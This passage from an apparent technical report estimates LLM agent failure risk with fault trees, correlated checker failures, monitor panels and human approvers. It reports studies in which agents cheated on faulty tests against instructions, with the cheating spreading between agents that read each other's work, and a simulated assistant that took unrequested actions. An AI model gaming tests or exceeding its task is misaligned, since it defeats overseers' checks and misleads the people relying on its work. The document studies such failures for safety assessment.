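| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Majority vote, predicted | – | – | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |
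| Majority vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% or 11.6–40.1% |

The vote was clearly better than the two weaker models, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The prediction came from the formula

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail),

where v is the probability that the voting program itself fails, here assumed to be 0.1 percent. For substances with several statements, the upper ends for Gemini and Qwen were about 13 and 44 percent. If they fail independently, both fail on 5.6 percent of requests, which accounts for most of the 6.9 percent that the formula gives for this class. A designer should therefore compare a vote with the best single model and not with the average.

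The researchers also varied v. Adding models cannot bring the system's failure probability below v, because every answer passes through the voting program. At v = 5 percent, the predicted interval rose to 8.3–10.8 percent, and its lower end was no better than that of Gemini alone. Assuming a shared cause for all of GPT-5-mini's failures had less effect. It raised the upper end from 6.2 to 7.2 percent, because GPT-5-mini contributes so few failures.

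The predicted and measured intervals overlap, but this only weakly supports the method. Both come from the same runs, so comparing them checks whether the arithmetic and assumptions are consistent, not whether the method can predict failures on new substances. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but they never failed together. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With seven substances, there is a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the two models' failures are unrelated.

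The main analysis treats ten readings of the same page as ten independent tests. The last column of the table instead counts each of the nine substances once, which makes the intervals so wide that the data can no longer separate the vote from the best model. The measured vote has two intervals in that column because it failed on acetone in one run out of ten, which may or may not count as a failed substance. Even these intervals cover only the uncertainty about the prior. For GPT-5-mini, no failures on nine independent substances would give a 95 percent upper bound of 28 percent on the failure probability, and the researchers did not choose the nine at random.

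GPT-5-mini and Qwen both answered all 20 calls for single-statement substances correctly, but their upper ends for that class were 7.6 and 13.7 percent. Qwen's upper end is higher because HIP-LLM shares evidence between classes, and Qwen failed many calls in the other class. The higher estimate is reasonable if the same weakness affects both classes, but too pessimistic if the single-statement pages are simply easy to read.

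The vote failed only once, when a call to Gemini was lost and the other two models had to agree. The hand-written network left out this fallback. At the upper ends for GPT-5-mini and Qwen, at least one of the two fails on 45 percent of requests with several statements, compared with 6.9 percent for the full vote. If 3 in 90 calls to Gemini are lost, as in the experiment, adding the fallback raises the upper end for these requests from 6.9 to about 8.2 percent. More careful estimates for the three models would not have revealed that the fallback was missing.

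### Confidence scores from the running agent

Tests estimate an agent's average failure probability over a mix of requests. A company might prefer to know whether the agent is right about the current invoice, and two studies try to estimate this from signals the models produce while they work. Both feed the signals into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. An AND or OR gate in a fault tree is a simple special case.

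*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes agents that prepare insurance data, fit a model of future claims, review the work and explain it. An LLM assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes. Custers and Aslansefat averaged the logarithms of these probabilities, adjusted the result using validation runs and used it as the probability that a step had succeeded. The workflow counts as successful only if every required step succeeds. In one example, steps with scores of around 80 percent therefore produced an overall score of 55 percent.

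The scores barely changed when the data was bad. On 20 altered datasets, the average score with Meta's Llama 2 model was 0.7342, against 0.7345 on the original data, even though the error in the insurance predictions rose by a fifth. Llama 2 had the highest score of the three models in the study but detected the fewest data problems, 45 percent. Qwen2.5 detected 90 percent with a score of only 0.58. Custers and Aslansefat therefore describe the network as a monitor, not as proof that an output is correct.

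In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. For the planning and evaluation steps, they measured how much repeated outputs differed in meaning. For the final step, they asked the model whether it was sure of its answer and used the probability it assigned to "yes". On 200 questions from the benchmark HotpotQA, a wrong answer received a higher failure score than a right one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predicted failure probabilities were off by 11 to 14 percentage points on average.

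On 200 questions from another benchmark, StrategyQA, the same network separated right from wrong answers only 56 to 61 percent of the time, and its probabilities were off by 48 to 49 points. The signals from planning and evaluation were worse than guessing on these questions. The network treats the answer as a failure if any step fails, so it cannot give a misleading signal less weight.

An assessor therefore cannot use such a score directly as the probability of a basic event. The company could still use it as a filter, for example by sending every low-scoring proposal to a person, and then test what share of the remaining proposals are wrong. That share is an ordinary probability of failure on demand, and it is valid even if the score has no exact meaning.

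### Deliberately broken tools

Some cut sets combine a faulty tool with an agent that fails to notice. Their probability is

P(tool fault) × P(agent passes it on | tool fault).

The company can estimate the first factor from the tool's operating records. Tool faults may be too rare for ordinary tests to reveal the second factor, so researchers cause them deliberately, a technique called fault injection. This technique is still uncommon in tests of agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares its benchmark with six earlier ones. Five of them inject no faults, and one does so only partly.

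Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* placed a small program between an agent and its tools to introduce faults, and ran five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with three OpenAI models. Each of five faults was tested in 45 runs. Slow replies did no harm in any run. When a tool returned obvious nonsense, the agent still gave the right answer in 37 runs, usually by ignoring the tool. When the tool's answer was slightly wrong, the agent gave a wrong answer without any warning in 24 runs according to the results table, or 26 according to the text. Either figure suggests that the second factor can be around one half for plausible errors, though five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The factor may be close to 1 for the payment agent, whose planner is told to copy the account number from M.

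A larger experiment used more realistic faults. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They had an LLM classify the failures and injected faults in the same proportions. Across 450 runs with faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most runs still finished, but their scores fell nearly as much, so a check that only confirms completion would miss most of the damage. In one model family, the larger of two versions withstood the faults no better than the smaller.

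These results do not supply the first factor. Iannillo and colleagues note that their proportions reflect what people report, not how often tools fail in operation. People are more likely to report faults that persist, and 91 percent of the injected faults were permanent. A drop in an average score is also not the probability that a particular deviation occurs. For the payment agent, the company would have to inject the deviations listed in its own annotations, such as an outdated account number from M, and count how many reach the payment tool.

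### An earlier calculation for driverless trains

Researchers combined a fault tree, a Markov model and a learned component before anyone applied these methods to LLM agents. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examines a driverless freight train that uses cameras to find obstacles on the track. The top event is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, and its tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

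Each detection module in their design has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module does too. The researchers left the channels' error probabilities as symbols in the Markov model so that they could insert values later. Published results suggested that neither channel could get its error probability below 2 percent, and their main example used 4 percent for each. A module then misses an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

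They assumed that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. At that frequency, one module alone would miss about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs). This is far above the limit. They therefore combined three modules and had the train brake unless all three agreed that the track was clear:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

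The result is almost 300 times better than required, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Nearly all of the improvement comes from multiplying six error probabilities as if the errors were independent. Gleirscher and colleagues proposed to check the independence of the two channels in a module by comparing which pixels each channel relies on, and to retrain the network if the two sets are related. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss an unusual obstacle. For independence between the three modules, they relied on different training and different image software.

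The result holds only if this assumption is very nearly true. To stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the three modules can all miss the same obstacle at most about 1.2 times in a million encounters. Each module misses 1,600 in a million, so all three can share at most about one in 1,300 of its misses. Confirming such a small share directly would take thousands of observed misses.

The LLM studies of 2025 and 2026 calculate a system figure from component tests in the same way, but replace the single error probability with an interval. Tunctürk and colleagues also include shared failures in their formula. They had to choose the proportion of shared failures themselves because nine substances were too few to estimate it.

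## Components that fail together

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is the most dangerous step in calculating an agent's fault tree. If two LLM checkers each miss 5 percent of wrong proposals and fail independently, both miss only 0.25 percent. If they always miss the same proposals, both miss 5 percent, and the calculated risk is 20 times too low. With a third such checker, it is 400 times too low. Falsely assuming independence causes much smaller errors at an OR gate, where it changes the result for two events by a factor of two at most.

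This mistake is easy to make with agents because a second LLM call costs far less than a second pump. Developers can easily add checkers, and a fault tree that multiplies their failure probabilities treats each one as failing independently. An assessor can record a blind spot shared by two components as a separate event, as in the cut set {s, h}, but that event still needs a probability, which could not be estimated from the vote on chemical hazards.

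### The beta factor

Reliability engineers allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. Suppose each of two components fails with probability p. They fail together for a shared reason with probability βp, and each fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p. Only the second kind of failure is independent, so

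P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For the two checkers, a beta factor of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 0.05 + (0.6 × 0.05)² = 0.0209, or 2.09 percent. This is more than eight times the figure for independent checkers, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures. A third checker hardly helps, because the model assumes that a shared failure defeats every checker at once:

| Beta factor | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
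|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 0.4 | 2.09% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The company can estimate the beta factor by giving both checkers the same 1,000 wrong proposals. The first will miss about 50. If the checkers are independent, the second will miss two or three of those 50. It will miss about five if the beta factor is 0.05, and about 21 if it is 0.4. A test of this size can therefore detect strong dependence, but it can't distinguish weak dependence from none.

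### From program versions to language models

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that such versions would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 separately written versions and a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such joint failures to ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning among programmers.

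Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already provided a theory of these coincident errors. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Even if two versions fail independently on each particular input, the average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The two versions are independent overall only if every input is equally difficult.

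Suppose 90 percent of wrong proposals are easy to spot, and a checker misses 1 percent of those and 41 percent of the rest. Its average miss rate is still 5 percent, but two such checkers both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69 percent of wrong proposals, nearly seven times the figure for independent checkers. This can happen even if the checkers have no component in common. If the assessor can tell easy proposals from hard ones, multiplying the miss rates within each class and then averaging the results gives the right answer, while multiplying the overall averages does not.

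LLMs give more reason to expect shared failures, because two agents may run on the same model and different models learn from overlapping text. Redundancy can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton later showed that several versions may deliver useful gains even when they don't fail independently. In the example with a beta factor of 0.4, the second checker catches more than half of the errors the first one misses.

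### Nine judges and about two votes

The best measurements of shared LLM failures come from panels of models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the items.

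Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. A correlation ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges are always wrong together. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the same discount that applies to repeated tests of one invoice. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

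The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. If the judges had had the same error patterns but erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94 percent. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. When the panel instead had to choose the better of two replies, it was right 93 percent of the time but still had only about two effective votes. All of these tasks were classifications or simple preferences, and newer models have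 replaced the ones tested, so a company should measure the correlation for its own checkers.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling products in online shops. Its 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, which leaves about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so changing the family helped more here than changing the prompt. The panel also did better than any single judge.

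The effective number describes how much information a panel's average vote carries, and an assessor shouldn't use it as an exponent at an AND gate. Two checkers with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 have an effective number of 1.43. If each checker fails with probability p = 5 percent, raising p to the power of 1.43 gives 1.4 percent, but the correct probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), or 2.15 percent.

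### A beta factor for LLM reviewers

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, converted the nine-judge result into a beta factor of about 0.46. They report that the expected range for diverse programmable electronics under IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05. By this estimate, the proportion of failures shared among LLMs from seven families is about nine times the upper end of that range.

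The conversion uses a model in which a shared cause either makes all reviewers miss a fault or has no effect on any of them. This model implies

β = ρ / (1 − p(1 − ρ)).

Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded the panel's effective number of votes to two, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4375, and assumed that each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults. Neither choice changes the beta factor much. It is 0.42 with the measured correlation of 0.391, and 0.49 with both that correlation and the judges' actual average error rate of 32 percent.

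Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that models auditing an agent share failures to the same extent as models judging sentences, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call indicative rather than established. The second is that shared failures are all-or-nothing. The correlation between pairs shows how often two reviewers fail together, but not how often three or nine do. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare their model with one in which difficulty varies gradually between faults, using the same 10 percent miss rate and correlation. Both models predict that two reviewers will both miss 4.9 percent of faults. The all-or-nothing model predicts that all nine of nine reviewers will miss 4.6 percent, while the gradual model predicts 0.9 percent.

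Kohli's results fit a model with gradual difficulty much better than the all-or-nothing model. Given the judges' average error rate and correlation, the all-or-nothing model predicts that all nine are wrong on about 16 percent of items, while a gradual model using a Beta distribution predicts 4.7 percent. The actual figure was 5.1 percent. For an AND gate with three or more similar checkers, the beta factor therefore gives a cautious upper estimate of how often they all fail together, and large panels may be somewhat better than the table above suggests.

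However, human disagreement about an item explains little of the dependence between the judges. When Kohli grouped the items by level of disagreement, the grouping explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A company that sorts invoices by how difficult its clerks find them may therefore miss much of the dependence between its checkers.

### The Six Sigma Agent

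Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, show how much can depend on the treatment of correlation. Their system splits a task into small steps, has five agents carry out each step and takes the majority answer. If they disagree too much, it adds more agents, up to 13. Each agent errs 5 percent of the time, and the target for the system is 3.4 errors per million steps, a standard from manufacturing.

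The paper allows for correlated errors with the formula

P(majority wrong) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρp,

where P_ind is the probability for independent agents. From this, Patel and colleagues conclude that 11 agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. The formula shows the opposite. At a correlation of 0.01, the last term alone is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, about 150 times the target of 0.0000034. At 0.99, the system would be almost as unreliable as one agent.

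The expression for the largest tolerable correlation mistakenly gives one minus the right answer. The correct limit for 13 agents is about 0.00005. With 11 agents, no correlation is tolerable, because even independent errors would give 5.8 wrong majorities per million. This agrees with another result in the paper, that 13 agents are needed at a 5 percent error rate.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With that correlation, their formula gives an error probability of about 0.004, more than 1,000 times the target of 3.4 per million. If difficulty varies gradually instead, the same correlation gives about 0.002 for 13 agents, which is also far above the target. Either result would be a large improvement on a single agent's 5 percent error rate.

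The paper presents 3.4 per million as an experimental result, but its appendix states that the error figures follow from the formula for independent agents. (For 13 agents, that formula gives about 1.0 per million.) The experiments also suggest that the formula doesn't fit. About 11 percent of steps had contested votes, such as three against two, whereas five independent agents with a 5 percent error rate would produce two or more errors in only 2.3 percent. Some of the difference may come from the system failing to match correct answers that were worded differently.

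### Different models reading the same wrong record

Even checkers with no common weakness fail together if they rely on the same false information, as P and C do when the record in M is wrong. Replacing C's LLM with one from another company would not prevent this.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes finding the smallest number of faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of the five read the same monitoring data, the number is one. Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals can't increase it. The number resembles the size of the smallest minimal cut set, and it depends just as much on how the system is described. If two reviewers use different interfaces to the same database, an assessor who stops at the interfaces will count two sources instead of one.

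He and Yu simulated a panel in which two of three reviewers had to approve an unsafe action, with one information source corrupted:

| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|
| Same model, shared source | 97.3% |
| Different models, shared source | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate sources | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate sources | 6.7% |

The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, including how often a corrupted source misleads a reviewer, so they don't show how often a real LLM would notice the problem. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database because a monitoring service reports no active queries, but network records and the database itself show that customers are still using it. In the experiment by Yu, Lu and colleagues, an error in a shared input did far more damage than one in a single agent's input. This suggests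 that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

Separate sources could also alert the company to a corrupted record by making reviewers disagree more often. In the simulation, reviewers disagreed in about 26 percent of cases when they shared a source and in about 91 percent when they didn't.

Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend deterministic checks, rather than more models, for the most important decisions. For the payment agent, this could be an ordinary program that compares the proposed account number with an approved list. The program wouldn't share an LLM's blind spots, but the list would have to come from somewhere other than M.

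When no measurements are available, He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, suggest treating reviewers from the same model family as highly or even fully correlated. They built a panel that combined different models, different roles and vetoes, and tested it on 500 cloud infrastructure scenarios. The panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe actions, compared with 18.5 percent for a single reviewer. This supports using varied panels but doesn't establish that the reviewers failed independently, because a veto can block an action that most of the panel would approve.

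### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because one copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that passed it, which their instructions forbade.

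Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated in 7 percent of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, and 94 percent of those that saw a cheat listed there as accepted also cheated.

If an assessor took the 7 percent cheating rate from tests of single agents and assumed independence, the probability that two agents both cheat would be 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5 percent. If the second agent sees that the first one's cheat was accepted, it cheats with probability 0.94, so the probability that both cheat is 0.07 × 0.94, or 6.6 percent. A beta factor measured on isolated agents would miss this dependence, which appears only when one agent can read the other's work.

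Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated. Warnings worked better when the record did not already show the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2.

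Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study, with different models from the same two companies, found the Anthropic model more likely to copy. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved programming, so the percentages don't carry over to payments. An assessor can still use the underlying finding by adding a connection to the architecture model wherever one agent can read another's output or its result.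 If two checkers don't need to see each other's verdicts before deciding, the developers can remove that connection.

Shared instructions can cause joint failures without any copying. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated without seeing anyone else's work. When the instructions left out that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. The sentence is a common cause for every agent that receives it, so the assessor should list shared prompts as well as shared models and records.

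### Why dependence helps at an OR gate

Suppose a task has two steps that each fail on 5 percent of requests, and the task fails if either step does. If the steps are independent, the task fails on 9.75 percent of requests. With a beta factor of 0.4, the steps fail together on 2.09 percent, so the task fails on 5 + 5 − 2.09 = 7.91 percent. If the steps always fail together, the task fails on 5 percent. Shared failures lower the risk here because two failures on one request ruin only one task.

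Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves this contrast between chains and redundant systems for positively dependent failures. The sum of the probabilities, 10 percent here, is an upper bound under any kind of dependence. An assessor can therefore add the probabilities of different cut sets without knowing how they are related, but the difficulty lies in multiplying the probabilities within each cut set.

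Li measured dependence in a two-step system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. In one version, the first answer limited the possible second answers, so an error in the first step forced an error in the second. This design, rather than anything the models had learned, produced a correlation close to 1. With a separate second task, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.78 across six LLMs and two datasets, averaging 0.30. Li compared steps that used the same model with steps that used different ones, and traced the remaining dependence to inputs that were hard for both steps. This matches Eckhardt and Lee's theory and suggests that switching models would not have removed the dependence.

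Directly measuring joint failures improved the upper bound by 13.7 percent over simple addition when there were enough test cases, but made it worse when there were too few. Li also shows that for three or more steps, overlaps between pairs don't determine the overall risk, and subtracting all of them can underestimate that risk. Simple addition at OR gates is probably good enough for most agents.

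### Conditional bounds, layer by layer

At an AND gate, an assessor can avoid assuming independence by measuring each safeguard on the errors that got past the ones before it. For the cut set {p, c, h}, the chain rule of probability gives

P(p, c and h) = P(p) × P(c | p) × P(h | p and c).

The company first measures how often P writes a wrong account number. It then tests C on P's actual mistakes, and the approver on the mistakes that C has passed. Any blind spot that P and C share is already included in the second factor, C's miss rate on P's mistakes, so the company doesn't need a separate beta factor.

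Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose building agents around such conditional guarantees. The first layer checks a plan against the user's instructions and the rules, the second checks whether the current surroundings allow the plan, and the third monitors its execution. For example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms may pass the first layer, but the second blocks one visit because a medical procedure is under way in that room. The second layer uses information unavailable to the first, which gives some reason to expect fewer shared failures. However, this is a position paper and does not measure how much the layers' failures overlap.

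The main difficulty is that each later factor is estimated from less data. Suppose P makes 50 mistakes in 50,000 invoices, C passes 10 of them, and the approver misses 2 of those 10. The point estimate is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 in 100,000. But with only ten cases, the 95 percent interval for the last factor runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The company can collect more of P's mistakes over time and run C on all of them, which takes less work than processing new invoices from start to finish.

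If the company knows only how often each safeguard fails on its own, it can still say that the probability of all of them failing is at most the smallest of the individual probabilities, provided these all refer to the same mix of requests. For the two checkers this bound is 5 percent, so the assessment can't count the second checker as reducing the risk until someone measures how often the two fail together. Bensalem and colleagues use a related bound for layers that must all work. If each of three layers meets its guarantee with probability 0.99, all three meet theirs with probability at least 0.97.

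Conditional estimates also become outdated when an earlier component changes. If the developers give P a new LLM, P will make different mistakes, and C may miss more or fewer of them even though C has not changed. The company then has to measure P(c | p) again, along with every later factor in the product.

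## The human approver as a component

Every cut set of the payment agent except {t} contains either h, the approver's failure to notice a wrong transfer, or g, a hold that opens without an answer. Most of the calculated risk is therefore proportional to the probability of h. For the cut sets that contain h, a company that sets this probability at 1 percent will report a risk 40 times lower than one that sets it at 40 percent. Both figures have some support, the first from nuclear engineering and the second from a 2026 experiment with people supervising an AI agent.

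### Misses and wrongful refusals

H can also fail by refusing a correct payment or answering too late. These failures need a separate tree with a top event such as "a supplier is not paid on time". In that tree, H's failures sit under an OR gate, because one refusal stops a payment even if R, P and C have all worked.

Requiring a second approver stops more wrong transfers but also blocks more correct ones. Suppose each approver misses 40 percent of wrong transfers and refuses 6 percent of correct ones, and both must approve each transfer. If they decide independently, the pair lets through 16 percent of wrong transfers and blocks about 12 percent of correct ones.

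Wrongful refusals also give the approver little reason to keep refusing. If 3 of 3,000 proposals a month are wrong, an approver with these error rates stops about two wrong transfers and 180 correct ones, so nearly every refusal turns out to have been unnecessary.

### Human reliability analysis

*P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Boring and Gertman, 2016), describes human reliability analysis as the study of how people contribute to a system's overall risk. The main output is a human error probability, the chance that someone fails to take the right action or takes a wrong one. Analysts adjust this probability for performance shaping factors, such as training, written procedures and the time available. The course's definition of human error excludes malevolent behaviour, so a fault tree needs a separate basic event for a clerk who approves a false transfer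 for a bribe.

The best-known early method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Its reference work, the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* by Guttmann and Swain, supplies estimated error probabilities for work in nuclear plants. An analyst splits a task into steps and finds an error probability for each. For the approver, the steps might be opening the invoice, reading the account number, comparing it with the proposal and pressing the right button.

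SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human) does not require this division into steps. According to worksheets from the NRC, the analyst starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, meaning working out what is going on, and 0.001 for action. Eight factors then multiply the nominal value. Noticing a wrong account number is mostly diagnosis, so an assessor might fill in the diagnosis worksheet (here the version for reactors at low power or shut down) as follows:

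| Factor | Condition at the approval gate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Stress | High, because of a heavy workload | 2 |
| Experience | High | 0.5 |
| Display | Poor | 10 |
| Complexity, procedures, fitness for duty, work processes | Nominal | 1 each |

The multipliers combine to S = 100. Multiplying this by 0.01 would give a probability of 1, and slightly worse conditions would push it above 1. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses

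P = N × S / (N × (S − 1) + 1),

where N is the nominal probability. The result is 1/1.99, or about 50 percent. The nominal 0.001 for pressing the wrong button adds almost nothing.

The assessor can also use the worksheet to compare remedies. A good display has a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 10, which leaves only two unfavourable factors and reduces the miss probability to 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Keeping the poor display but giving the approver enough time reduces the probability to 10 percent.

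SPAR-H has a counterpart to the beta factor. If one team checks the same thing twice in quick succession and in the same place, the method assumes complete dependence, so the second check adds no protection. Under low dependence, the probability that the second check also misses is (1 + 19P)/20, where P is its miss probability without dependence, so it is always at least 5 percent.

### Approval rates and miss rates

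To find out whether these numbers transfer to AI agents, an assessor needs to know how often people let wrong actions through. Developers more often publish the share of requests that people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − r) + e × m,

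where e is the share of requests that are wrong, r is the probability that the approver refuses a correct request, and m is the probability that the approver misses a wrong one. If one request in 1,000 is wrong and the approver never refuses a correct one, the approval rate is 99.9 percent for a perfect approver and 100 percent for one who never looks. A rate of 97 percent could come from a perfect approver who receives 3 percent wrong requests, or from someone who refuses 3 percent of requests at random.

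Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, but points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate at which they miss wrong requests has to come from experiments in which someone knows which requests are wrong.

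### Two experiments with known errors

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the tasks, a miss rate of 40 percent, and refused about 6 percent of the required ones. Overall, they approved about 73 percent of actions.

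Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the miss rate is 32 percent. IDHEAS-ECA, another method from the NRC, treats detection and decision-making as separate functions, so someone who notices an unrequested phone call and likes the idea has not failed to detect anything. Few people would knowingly approve a wrong account number, so Yan's figure is better evidence about agents that exceed their task than about misdirected payments.

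Anthropic tested whether people catch errors that are less a matter of preference. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. 143 of them refused it, a miss rate of 86 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click through quickly are also more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

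Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. Still, the sample is large enough to leave little doubt that most people in this setting missed an obvious error.

The published counts also show how the two safeguards overlap. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, a miss rate of 95 percent. Their miss rate on commands the check had blocked was 85 percent. For the payment agent, the relevant rate is H's miss rate on what C has passed, because H sees nothing else.

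### How far the nuclear tables transfer

Both experiments found miss rates far above SPAR-H's nominal 1 percent. The worksheet gives 83 percent, close to the result for the testers, if the assessor assumes barely adequate time, a poor display and extreme stress. But nothing suggests that people clicking through prompts in a paid study were under extreme stress. If the worksheet matches a measurement only after someone has chosen the factors to fit it, an assessor can't rely on it to predict the miss rate at the next approval gate.

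The tables also describe control-room work, where trained operators have instruments meant to draw their attention to trouble. The approver sees a wrong transfer in the same form as hundreds of correct ones. An assessor could enter tiredness as degraded fitness for duty, but SPAR-H has no factor for how rare errors are or for who wrote the explanation on the screen.

The list of factors is still a good guide to what might go wrong. Boring and Gertman report that at Three Mile Island in 1979, the indicator lights for a relief valve did not show its true position, and much of the reactor's coolant escaped through the open valve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of incident reports, gives a modern example. A prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

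The size of the multipliers is harder to defend. In the calculation above, a better display made misses ten times less likely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company should therefore measure the effect of a new approval screen before lowering h.

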